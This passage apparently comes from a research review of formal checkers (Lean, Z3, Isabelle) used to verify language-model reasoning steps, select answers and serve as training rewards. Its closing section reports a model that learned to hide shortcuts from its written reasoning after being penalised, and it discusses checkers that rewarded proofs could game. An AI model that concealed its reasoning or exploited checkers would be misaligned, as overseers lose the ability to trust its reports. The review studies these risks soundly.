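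A program can easily accept a flawed step if it checks only whether the step is compatible with the facts. In one example, Alice scores higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. A model concludes that Diana scores higher than Bob. Z3 will find this compatible with the facts, although it doesn't follow from them. The program should instead use Z3 to check whether the facts also allow Bob to score at least as high as Diana. They do, so the step should be rejected.

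Another example shows a meaningless disproof. The problem is to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The right answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10, but the model answers 81. Its program uses Z3 to check whether 3 × 27³ can equal (3k)³ for some integer k, which has nothing to do with the problem. No such k exists, so the program prints "DISPROVED". The model's answer is wrong, but the program would also have printed this if the model had answered 27.

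Cao and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors can produce incorrect feedback, especially for ambiguous or commonsense descriptions. In a set of 103 reasoning traces translated for their training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted 68.9% perfectly, compared with 48.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Taken literally, the 39.3% figure would mean that a typical ten-step solution with the right answer contains about four false or invalid steps. That seems inconsistent with the human ratings by Uesato and colleagues, who found at least one wrong step in about one in eight right answers from a model trained on outcomes. Their problems were easier, and harder problems produce more flawed reasoning, but four wrong steps in ten would often lead to a wrong answer. The figure most likely reflects a lot of bad translation as well as bad reasoning, and the paper provides no way to separate them.

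### Why a pass usually means more than a failure

When a step is translated accurately into Lean and its hypotheses are consistent, a pass or a refutation can be trusted. The verdict is still uncertain if the prover neither proves nor refutes the step, because it may have missed a proof.

When translations can be wrong, the value of a verdict also depends on how many of the steps are sound to begin with. The table below assumes that sound steps pass 87% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and varies the other two quantities:

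| Share of steps that are sound | Share of flawed steps that pass | Sound steps among passes | Sound steps among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 99% | 57% |
| 90% | 40% | 95% | 66% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 69% | 18% |

The first row resembles the pattern in the LeanPRM audit, where passes were almost always right and failures were often wrong. The second row does too, even though its checker accepts four times as many flawed steps. When most steps are sound, most of the steps that pass will be sound, even if the checker is poor at catching errors. In the third row, where half of the steps are flawed, a failure is about as reliable as a pass.

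A high share of sound steps among passes therefore doesn't show that a checker is hard to fool. To test that, researchers would have to start with steps known to be flawed and count how many pass. The whole-proof audit of LeanPRM comes closest to such a test. The judge found errors in 28 proofs, and only 1 of those had passed. But in LeanPRM, one model wrote both versions of each step and another compared them. The result may not hold for a system like Safe, which translates finished solutions and has no such comparison.

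## Experiments that use the verdicts to choose or correct solutions

Unreliable verdicts can still be useful if sound solutions tend to get better verdicts than flawed ones. Researchers have tested this without training the reasoning model. Some use the verdicts to choose among finished solutions, and others show them to the model while it works. Both groups mainly measure how many final answers are right.

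### Voting among verified solutions

In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) used an early version of the idea with Isabelle, another proof assistant. They wanted to improve on majority voting, which takes the most common answer among several solutions. Minerva, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a language model turned the problem and the proposed answer into an Isabelle theorem. In one problem, a herd of two-humped camels (c) and one-humped dromedaries (d) has 180 heads and 304 humps, and the answer in one solution is 56 dromedaries. The theorem is that if c + d = 180 and 2c + d = 304, then d = 56.

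Minerva then rewrote the solution as an outline of a formal proof, and Isabelle's automated tools tried to fill the gaps. A solution counted as verified if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The method chose the most common answer among the verified solutions. If there were none, it used an ordinary majority vote.

| Problems | One solution | Majority vote | Verified vote, Minerva translates | Verified vote, GPT-3.5 translates |
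|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.6% | 67.2% | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| MATH, number theory | 12.2% | 23.7% | 31.9% | 36.1% |
| MATH, algebra | 33.3% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| MATH, prealgebra | 34.1% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| MultiArith (simple word problems) | 85.7% | 96.6% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

The last two columns use the same solutions and differ only in which model translated the problems, so a better translator accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K. Because of the fallback, problems that Isabelle can't handle don't lower accuracy. The method can still lower it if a wrong answer passes and the right one doesn't, because unverified solutions then lose their votes.

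Much of the benefit came from checking the answer rather than the steps. When Zhou and colleagues removed the outline and had Isabelle's tools try to prove the theorem directly, accuracy on the MATH problems fell by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. In number theory, about two-thirds of the gain over majority voting remained. The tools can often solve an easy problem without an outline if it has been translated correctly.

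A solution's steps matter when the tools can't prove its answer directly. In one problem, two numbers have a least common multiple of 3,720 and a greatest common divisor of 8, and one of them is 120. The tools proved that the other is 248 only after a solution supplied the step that the product of the two numbers equals 3,720 × 8. Solutions that gave 248 without justification did not lead to a proof.

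Checking the translations mattered about as much as the outline did. The method discards theorems with contradictory hypotheses and asks the language model whether each translation is faithful. Without the faithfulness check, accuracy on prealgebra was 58.4%, slightly lower than with a plain majority vote.

### Scoring a solution by its verdicts

Liu and colleagues combined Safe's verdicts on the steps into one score by training an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It takes only the verdicts as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that predicts whether the final answer is right. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were enough to train it.

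The LSTM's input includes the number of steps in a solution but not its text, so the LSTM can't evaluate the mathematics directly. If longer solutions are wrong more often, part of its success could come from length rather than from Lean. Shuffling the verdicts among solutions of the same length would separate the two effects.

Safe multiplies the LSTM's score by that of a process reward model, with a weight that sets the balance between them. A very low score from either one therefore drags down the total. This worked best of the four combinations that Liu and colleagues tried. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 when each method chooses among five solutions:

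| Method | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 49.1% | 26.1% | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 24.8% | 78.9% | 39.3% |
| Verdicts alone | 55.1% | 33.0% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Best process reward model | 58.1% | 34.7% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Two ordinary reward models | 59.6% | 35.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| Safe | 60.0% | 36.3% | 80.4% | 52.4% |
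| Perfect choice | 70.8% | 48.9% | 87.8% | 62.6% |

For Llama 3.1, the verdicts alone achieved a little over a quarter of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring. Safe achieved half.

Combining any two scorers tends to help, so the important control is the row for two ordinary reward models. It pairs Math-Shepherd with ArmoRM, which scores whole solutions. On Llama 3.1's solutions, ArmoRM alone reached 55.1%, the same as the verdicts alone. Adding it to Math-Shepherd gave 59.6%, while Safe reached 60.0%, a difference of about two problems in 500. Safe is ahead for all four models, including by 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math. Lean's verdicts probably add a little that a second reward model doesn't.

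The gains on GSM8K were even smaller. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models solved these problems so reliably that the LSTM had too few wrong solutions to learn from.

The Safe paper estimates that its method needs four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model. The same computation could instead be used to generate more solutions and score them with a reward model that needs less computation. Checking was the better use of computation for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but sampling more solutions remained competitive for Llama 3. The paper also acknowledges that Safe's advantage is sometimes insignificant when the methods use similar amounts of computation.

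### Selection with stronger models

In Safe, the steps were translated by GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the Llama models whose solutions it checked. When GPT-4o also wrote the solutions, the verdicts alone did no better than a majority vote. Checks in Isabelle had also helped weak models most. With the 62-billion-parameter Minerva as the translator, they raised accuracy on GSM8K over majority voting by 20.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter solver, but by only 3.2 points for a 540-billion-parameter one. Some of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from a strong translator's knowledge rather than from formal proof.

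Ospanov and colleagues later tested Safe on newer models, alongside their own system, HERMES. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 18.7% | 71.3% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| Majority vote of five | 20.0% | 64.7% | 48.0% | 58.7% |
| Skywork reward model, best of five | 30.7% | 72.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
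| Safe, best of five | 22.0% | 80.0% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Safe with a newer translator and prover | 21.3% | 80.7% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| HERMES, one solution | 28.0% | 84.0% | 66.7% | 74.7% |

Safe helped o3-mini considerably, but on DeepSeek-V3.2 it did worse than a majority vote and slightly worse than no selection. A newer translator and prover raised its score by six points, but it still did worse than the vote. The standard deviation between runs is 1.6 to 5.8 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. A plausible explanation for the poor results is that on hard problems, checks fail more often because of the limits of the translator and prover than because of a mistake in the solution.

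Zhou and Zhang (2025) allowed looser checks in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*. When they had a language model translate whole solutions into the proof assistant Coq, fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. Their system, MATH-VF, translates solutions into a simpler formal language that permits gaps between steps. DeepSeek-V3 then uses the tools SymPy and Z3 to help judge whether each conclusion follows from the few statements it depends on, so a pass is not a formal proof.

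MATH-VF chooses, from eight solutions, the shortest one in which every step passes. Compared with majority voting, it gained about half a point on solutions by DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, lost 0.7 points on solutions by Qwen2.5-72B, and gained 5.0 points on solutions by the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. But having DeepSeek-V3 judge the steps in ordinary language, without tools or translation, was enough to gain 3.9 of those 5.0 points.

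Zhou and Zhang also tested how well MATH-VF finds errors in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with labeled mistakes. MATH-VF scored 74.1 on average, while a trained process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3. MATH-VF scored higher than that model on one of the four problem sets, OlympiadBench, and much lower on grade-school problems.

The newest of these selection experiments, *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026), selects answers without trying to prove them. Feng and Shi tested Gemini 3 Pro and two 8-billion-parameter models. The solving model lists eight possible answers in order of confidence, and each becomes a Lean theorem stating that the answer is correct. Their system, BASE, picks the highest-ranked answer whose theorem statement compiles. They chose this weak test because their prover succeeded too rarely with one attempt per statement, and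 they acknowledge that passing it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

BASE translates one answer, then edits that statement to fit each of the other seven. This was more accurate than translating all eight separately for every model and benchmark, by up to 23 points, and took about a fifth as many calls to the translator. The likely reason is that separate translations differ by chance, so the right answer can lose because its translation didn't compile. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit over majority voting.

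### Showing the verdicts to the model

Selection can't help if every candidate is wrong. HERMES avoids this limit because the model can abandon a bad step while still writing the solution. In the main experiment, HERMES raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.0% to 70.0% (15 to 21 problems). The five-run averages in the table show a slightly larger gain. Accuracy also rose from 95.8% to 98.4% on MATH-500, and from 25.6% to 33.6% on HARDMath2, a set of graduate-level applied mathematics problems.

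These gains are harder to attribute to a stronger model's knowledge, because HERMES's translator and prover are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2. But the model might benefit simply from pausing to restate each important step. Ospanov and colleagues tested parts of the system with DeepSeek-V3.1, which provides some evidence on this:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's automated tactics only | 93.0% | 50.0% |
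| With the memory of proved steps | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| With the prover | 97.0% | 60.0% |
| With both | 97.4% | 66.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 alone averaged 48.0% on AIME and 95.6% on MATH-500. With only the automated tactics, the model still paused and submitted steps, but it did about as well as that on AIME and worse on MATH-500. Pausing therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, which appeared only when a capable prover could settle more of the steps. The memory helped only when combined with the prover, and its effect on AIME was two problems.

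The number of translation attempts mattered even more. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on HARDMath2, Ospanov and colleagues varied how often HERMES could try to translate a step and how often it could try to prove it:

| Translation attempts | 1 proof attempt | 4 proof attempts | 8 proof attempts | 16 proof attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 30.3% | 30.8% | 31.8% |
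| 8 | 23.2% | 30.8% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

With four proof attempts, increasing the number of translation attempts from one to four raised accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%. With only one translation attempt, extra proof attempts did not raise accuracy, because steps that failed to translate never reached the prover.

DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48 (about 23%) of the HARDMath2 problems without HERMES, so checking with only one translation attempt was worse than not checking. Inconclusive verdicts may have made the model less likely to rely on sound steps, and repeated checks may have used up its limited space for reasoning. Uncheckable steps can lower accuracy even when the system doesn't treat them as wrong.

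Zhou and Zhang also used their checks to correct solutions. If a solution fails, MATH-VF sends the solver an explanation of what went wrong and asks for a new solution. This raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 89.5% to 92.4%. When DeepSeek-V3 criticized its own solutions without the formal tools, it reached only 90.1%. DeepSeek-V3 was both the solver and the judge, so the difference can't come from a stronger judge. Correction also did better than using the checks to choose among eight of DeepSeek-V3's solutions, which gave 90.5%.

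Work on puzzles also suggests that early feedback is valuable. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that interrupts a reasoning model when a checking program finds a problem. Across 281 maze attempts that received feedback, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.40 to 0.88 after the first message. Later messages added less, mainly because the attempts that received them were already more likely to succeed.

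Ospanov and colleagues estimate that HERMES, even including the translator and the prover, uses about as much computation as writing one ordinary solution, and much less than choosing among five. For DeepSeek-V3.1, no selection method matched HERMES, even with 60 solutions per problem. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, ArmoRM and the improved version of Safe both did better than HERMES on MATH-500 with 20 or more solutions, but they used about 28 times as many tokens.

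### Why a good selector can be a poor reward

HERMES's results, together with Safe's on older models, indicate that Lean's verdicts help identify correct solutions. The results are weaker evidence about whether the reasoning is sound, because these experiments score the final answer.

These experiments also put very little optimization pressure on the checker. If a model writes a certain solution with probability p, choosing among N samples returns that solution with probability at most Np, since it must first appear among the samples. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a phrasing that always gets perfect verdicts, even when the mathematics is wrong. Best-of-five selection would return such a solution for at most one problem in 2,000. This would lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, far too little for any of these experiments to detect.

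In reinforcement learning, each update would make a phrasing that gets a wrong step past the checker more common, so a flaw too rare to notice in a selection experiment could come to dominate the model's output. HERMES tests the checker somewhat harder than selection does, because the model can reword a step until it passes. But HERMES does not train the model to pass the checker, so the model does not learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

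Liu and colleagues say that Safe could in theory serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they left this to future work, partly because of the computation it would require. Training a model against Lean can lead to different results, as Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for writing complete Lean proofs after its ordinary reasoning. Few of the proofs compiled, and most of those that did consisted of a single tactic that had little to do with the reasoning it was supposed to check.

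## Experiments that use the verdicts as a reinforcement learning reward

The most direct way to test a Lean reward would be to train a model on mathematics in ordinary language, check its steps in Lean, and reward it for the steps that pass. Several experiments have tested parts of this approach. In PRoSFI, Chen and colleagues rewarded verified steps in logic puzzles. Cao and colleagues let their models run checks while solving mathematical problems, but did not use the results in the reward. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) trained models on logic puzzles and proposed a Lean reward for later work. Kim and Yun rewarded individual tactics in proofs that their model wrote directly in Lean.

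| Experiment | What the model writes | Checker | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Logic puzzles, with a formal record of each step | Lean or another prover | The answer and every step's verdict |
| Cao and colleagues | Mathematics, logic and general questions, with Python programs | Z3 and SymPy | The answer and the format |
| Bao and colleagues | Logic puzzles | A program that applies the puzzle's rules | The answer |
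| Kim and Yun | Lean proofs | Lean | The whole proof and each tactic |

### Logic puzzles with formal premises

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 769 puzzles from ProverQA, a synthetic dataset. Each puzzle lists premises and asks whether a statement is true. They removed the puzzles with the answer "uncertain", so every remaining answer was either true or false.

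In one puzzle, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for hers. The question is whether it is true that she does not gain community respect. The model first reasons in ordinary language between two tags that mark its thinking. It then writes a summary made of records. The first record concludes that Hattie stands up for her principles, names the two premises it uses, and gives the logical rule. Checking it amounts to proving a theorem like this:

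```lean
theorem first_record (Person : Type) (Hattie : Person)
    (courage stands_up : Person → Prop)
    (h3 : courage Hattie)
    (h4 : ∀ x, courage x → stands_up x) :
    stands_up Hattie := by
  exact h4 Hattie h3
```

The second record uses this conclusion and the remaining premise to reject the statement. An answer earns the full reward only if it is right and every record passes.

Chen and colleagues compared PRoSFI with an ordinary outcome reward. They also trained a version that had to write complete Lean proofs after its reasoning, with the same reward levels as PRoSFI. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid. The "hard" test set has 64 puzzles and the "extra" set has 128 more difficult ones, with 16 answers to each puzzle:

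| Training | Hard: right | Hard: right and sound | Extra: right | Extra: right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard puzzles correctly, about the same as guessing, and 9.0% of its answers were sound. Training with the outcome reward doubled the share of right answers, but only about a quarter of those had sound reasoning. After training with PRoSFI, about four fifths of the right answers had sound reasoning.

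The unsound solutions often replaced logic with plausible associations. In one, the model went from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless", although the premises did not connect these traits. In another, Alvaro was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals, and the model concluded that he had overcome the challenge.

The soundness figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts on 20 outputs by hand. They agreed with all ten verdicts on outputs from the model trained on outcomes, but found the judge slightly too strict on the ten from PRoSFI, where it flagged an unnecessary premise and a misnamed rule. Such strictness would understate PRoSFI's advantage. However, only three of the ten PRoSFI outputs were completely correct, far fewer than a score of 76% would suggest, so they were probably not a random sample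 from the hard set. Twenty outputs are also too few to rule out a moderate bias in either direction.

A bigger weakness is that the two main versions differ in format as well as in reward. PRoSFI's prompt instructs the model to write small steps with named premises and rules, which could improve the reasoning regardless of the reward. The paper has no version that writes the same records but is rewarded only for its answer. It is also unclear whether the model trained on outcomes saw the premises in formal notation. According to the main text it did, but the prompt in the appendix contains only ordinary language.

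The version with complete Lean proofs provides some evidence about the effect of format. Only 13.8% of its answers on the hard set and 4.4% on the extra set earned the full reward, so for most answers its reward was close to an outcome reward, but with formal output. Its soundness was 11 points higher than the outcome version's on the hard set and slightly lower on the extra set. Formal output alone therefore doesn't seem to explain a gain of 54 points, though writing Lean scripts is quite different from writing short records.

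This version also shows why the size of a step matters. The proofs that compiled were typically a single call to `simp`, and if one such call can get from the premises to the answer, the model earns the full reward whatever it wrote beforehand. PRoSFI's records make this harder because each one gives the checker a separate conclusion to check.

Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to identify each person from what they say. They trained on puzzles with three to seven people and tested on two to eight:

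| People in the puzzle | Outcome reward: right | Outcome reward: right and sound | PRoSFI: right | PRoSFI: right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 64.8% | 99.8% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 69.1% | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 99.3% | 91.0% |
| 8 | 94.3% | 47.9% | 97.4% | 80.9% |

These results address one doubt about ProverQA, where a model can get half the answers right by guessing. With eight people there are 256 possible answers, so guessing would almost never give the right one. The outcome reward still produced many right answers with flawed reasoning, and PRoSFI again reduced their number considerably.

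### Why puzzles are an easy case

ProverQA gives every premise in both Lean's notation and ordinary language. The model copies the predicates, such as the one for moral courage, and combines them into new statements. It never has to choose between natural numbers and integers, find a missing condition, or decide what to count in a counting argument. These tasks caused many of the translation errors in Safe, HERMES and ProofFlow.

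The proofs are also easy enough that Chen and colleagues could verify most steps with simple tactics such as `aesop` and `simp`, or with a solver such as Z3. This makes the all-steps rule practical. If a checker recognizes 99% of valid steps, a valid ten-step solution passes about 90% of the time. At the 87% that HERMES reached on MATH, only about 25% of valid ten-step solutions would pass and earn the full reward.

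PRoSFI also rarely has to deal with uncheckable steps, because every useful deduction in such a puzzle can be stated formally. It is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from verified steps to reason more soundly, but it doesn't test whether the method would still work with a translator that makes errors and leaves gaps when formalizing mathematics.

### Other step rewards for logic

PRoSFI improved soundness much more than accuracy, partly because the outcome reward had already brought accuracy above 90%. Step rewards can also raise accuracy when there is more room for improvement. Ali and colleagues tested SPRING, their reward for valid and novel steps, on four language models. In the best cases, models trained with SPRING solved 15.4 percentage points more of the ZebraLogic grid puzzles than those trained with the strongest outcome-only method, and 11.4 points more of the AR-LSAT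 questions, which come from a law school admission test.

*Logic-Verified GRPO* describes a smaller experiment with Z3 and a 3-billion-parameter model. One version gave credit for each valid step, and the other judged the whole chain as right or wrong. Both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points over the starting model. The main advantage of crediting each step was better calibration, meaning the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

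*LogicReward* (2025) also uses a theorem prover to test the logic of each step, and a translation technique called soft unification to make ordinary language less ambiguous. According to a PaperNotes summary of the paper, the prover is Isabelle, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 11.6% and o4-mini by 2% on logic and language inference tasks. Bao and colleagues point out that this method uses the verdicts to build training data, not as a reward while the model learns. The model sees examples selected in advance, so it has less opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the checker.

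### Checks inside the reasoning

Cao and colleagues wanted verification to guide a model while it writes. After writing a step in ordinary language, their model can add a Python program to check the step or calculate something. A separate environment runs the program and inserts its output into the text, and the model continues from there.

Cao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for 14,117 examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the programs. The researchers ran each program and compared its output with the output Claude had predicted. If the two differed only slightly, they had a model rewrite the reasoning to fit the real output. The comparison checks whether a program produces the output Claude predicted, but not whether the program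 tests the reasoning step it accompanies.

In the second stage, they used GRPO on 3,525 harder problems. The reward for a response in the right format is

R = 1 − (penalty for unknown tags) − (penalty for too many program runs) + C

where C is 3 for a right answer, minus up to 0.4 if its length differs from that of the reference answer, and −3 for a wrong one. A clean response therefore earns up to 4 with a right answer and −2 with a wrong one. Responses with serious faults, such as endless repetition or no readable answer, get a fixed penalty, for which the paper gives inconsistent values.

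This formula does not depend on whether a program printed "proved" or "disproved". A model loses no reward for ignoring a disproof if it still reaches the right answer. A verdict can affect the reward only indirectly, by changing what the model writes next, although the paper's abstract describes the method as penalizing intermediate fallacies. During the first 40 steps of training, the average number of checks per response fell from 2.3 to 1.9, which is consistent with a reward that gives no credit for checking.

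To measure the benefit, Cao and colleagues trained a second set of 7-billion-parameter models on the same data without the programs. The average covers six benchmarks in logic, mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Average | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary language, fine-tuning only | 36.3% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary language, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 54.4% |
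| With programs, fine-tuning only | 49.8% | 77.2% |
| With programs, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 78.6% |

The final difference is 14.9 points, but 13.5 of them were already there after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 2.1 points with programs and 0.7 without, so most of the benefit came from learning to write programs and read their output. When Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, the average was only 42.7%.

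The control is also weak. Training on ordinary language lowered the model's MATH-500 score from where it started, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard instruction-following version, scored 75.0%. Something in that training evidently worked badly for the model, which makes the gap look larger.

A model can also use programs to calculate, as well as to check logic. SimpleTIR, a model of similar size that uses Python mainly for calculation, scored higher than Cao and colleagues' model in mathematics, with 82.6% against 78.6% on MATH-500 and 41.0% against 20.8% on AIME 2024. Cao and colleagues' model scored higher in logic, with 51.0% against 37.0% on KOR-Bench. The two models had different training data, but the scores suggest that running checks helps most with deduction and that calculation matters more for these mathematical problems.

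Cao and colleagues report one measurement of the reasoning steps themselves. A language model classified the program results in samples taken during training, and the share it labeled "satisfiable" rose from 14.7% at training step 20 to 17.0% at step 60. They interpret this as a sign of increasingly sound reasoning, but "satisfiable" means only that Z3 found values that meet all the conditions. To test whether a conclusion follows, a program normally has Z3 look for a counterexample, so the reasoning step is valid if the conditions are *not* satisfiable. One of the paper's examples, about the elasticity of demand, works this way. It is impossible to tell whether a rising share is good or bad without knowing what each program tested.

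### When every step needs a check

In their first version, Cao and colleagues required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after every part of the reasoning. This made the models worse at mathematics. A calculation produces a number, not a verdict, so a model that needs a sum has to turn it into a claim before the checker can give one. The first half of this program does that, and the second half just calculates:

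```python
from z3 import *

# Required check: the model must already have a sum to test
s = Solver()
s.add(Not(IntVal(347) + 585 == 932))
print("proved" if s.check() == unsat else "disproved")

# Direct calculation: Python supplies the sum
print(347 + 585)
```

In the first half, the model has to work out 932 by itself, the part it is likely to get wrong. If it had written 922, the program would report an error without giving the right number. The model also has to write more code, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

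This version produced the earlier example of a meaningless disproof, in which the model answered 81 instead of 27. After the disproof, the model wrote that the check had "initially seemed to have an error" but on closer inspection confirmed 81. Trying a few small cubes would have been simpler and given the right answer.

Cao and colleagues then made the checks optional. The model could calculate in Python without stating a verdict and save formal checks for logical steps. They report that mathematics scores improved substantially while logic scores stayed about as high.

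A Lean reward could create a similar problem. If every step has to be a provable claim, the reward encourages a model to state guessed results that the prover can confirm, instead of showing how it found them. Lean would correctly accept 347 + 585 = 932, and under the share rule each such claim would also raise the score. It seems better to exclude plans and calculations from the count and require proofs of the inferences that depend on them, although someone then has to classify each step.

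### A Lean reward that remains a proposal

Bao and colleagues studied how models handle puzzles with contradictory premises. Given A, "A implies B" and "not B", GPT-4o often identified the conflict and then concluded B anyway. The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, to check for contradictions before deducing anything.

Only the last of the four training stages used reinforcement learning. To find the right answer to each puzzle, a program applied the puzzle's rules repeatedly until they produced no new conclusions. The model received +1 if its answer matched the program's and −1 if it didn't. This is an outcome reward, since the program didn't check the model's steps. After this stage, both models correctly answered every test puzzle with contradictory premises, up from 34.4% after the previous stage. The success is narrow because all the puzzles came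 from a single template.

Bao and colleagues propose an extension that uses Lean. The reward would be +1 for each tactic the Lean kernel accepts, −1 for one that fails, and 0 if the reasoning is incomplete. They tried the checking on eight examples they had written by hand, and Lean gave the expected verdict on all eight, in about 0.36 seconds each. They have not trained a model with this reward, and their appendix lists this as future work.

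They also translated 187 questions from their benchmark into Lean with a rule-based program. Lean accepted proofs for 104 of the 105 statements that follow from their premises. For statements labeled false, it accepted a proof of the opposite in only 30 of 82 cases. The benchmark labels a statement false whenever it does not follow from the premises, but Lean can prove the opposite only if the opposite follows from them. Lean accepted no proofs of the opposite for the 20 false statements where Bao and colleagues had deleted an essential rule. A program wrote all of these proofs mechanically, so the test is weak evidence of how well Lean would check a model's own reasoning.

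For a reward, they suggest using Lean for statements that follow from the premises and their original program for the rest. Lean can prove both a statement and its opposite from contradictory premises, so a reward for any accepted proof would reward either answer. In their example, the model therefore has to prove the contradiction itself to earn the reward.

### Crediting tactics when nothing needs translating

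Kim and Yun avoided translation errors by training models that write only Lean. Their credit rule, described earlier, adds a score for each tactic to the usual outcome advantage. Lean already checks every proof for the outcome reward, so finding the first error takes almost no extra computation.

They trained on 10,000 theorems, with four proofs for each, and compared the combined reward with its two parts. The table gives the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems:

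| Reward | STP-Lean: MiniF2F | STP-Lean: ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover: MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover: ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

With 64 attempts, adding tactic scores to the outcome reward raised STP-Lean's score by 1.3 points on MiniF2F but did not raise it on ProofNet. DeepSeek-Prover gained 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. Most standard deviations are between 0.3 and 1 point, so several of these differences could be chance. With 32 attempts, the gains were between 0.8 and 1.4 points in all four comparisons, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

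The controls suggest that it matters slightly which token of a tactic gets the credit. STP-Lean solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F problems when the credit went to the first token of each tactic and 57.5% when it went to the last. The first token names the tactic, so crediting it may help a model choose the right one. In one competition problem, the original model tried to prove x < 45/8 immediately with `nlinarith` and failed. The trained model first derived some intermediate facts and then used the same tactic successfully.

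The time limit for checking also affected what the models learned. Proofs that took Lean longer than the limit counted as failures. A 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it. A 15-second limit gave the best results overall and sometimes beat a 30-second limit, perhaps because it encouraged concise proofs. In a system for ordinary mathematics, the same pressure would favor steps that are quick to check, whether or not they are the clearest.

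These small gains are a poor guide to what step rewards could do for ordinary solutions. When a model writes in Lean, the outcome reward already guarantees that every step of a successful proof is valid, so tactic scores can only help the model learn faster from its failures. An ordinary solution can reach the right answer through invalid steps, so step verdicts add information that the outcome reward lacks. That may be why PRoSFI changed soundness so much while Kim and Yun's scores changed little. However, Kim and Yun's verdicts contained no translation errors, which a system for ordinary mathematics would have to handle.

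None of these experiments uses Lean's verdicts on single steps to reward mathematics written in ordinary language. PRoSFI uses verdicts on single steps as a reward, but its problems are puzzles. Cao and colleagues use mathematical problems without making the verdicts part of the reward. Chen and colleagues propose general reasoning in ordinary language as future work, and expect it to require more diverse data and stronger models.

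### Does the reward change the reasoning or only the writing?

A reward for written reasoning can change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answer. Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

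A formal checker is harder to satisfy than a penalty for admitting certain things, because the model has to produce steps that follow logically. But the model could still find the answer through a shortcut and then write a valid argument for it. Someone who only wants a correct proof can ignore how the model found it, as mathematicians do when they publish a tidy proof of a result they first guessed. However, an argument written afterward could mislead someone who reads the reasoning to learn why a model did something.

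One response, used in PRoSFI, is to check only the solution that the model presents. The checker reads the records in the summary, and the reward doesn't depend on what the model writes between the thinking tags. The model can guess, try a bad approach or reverse a conclusion there without a penalty, so the reward doesn't directly encourage it to hide these steps.

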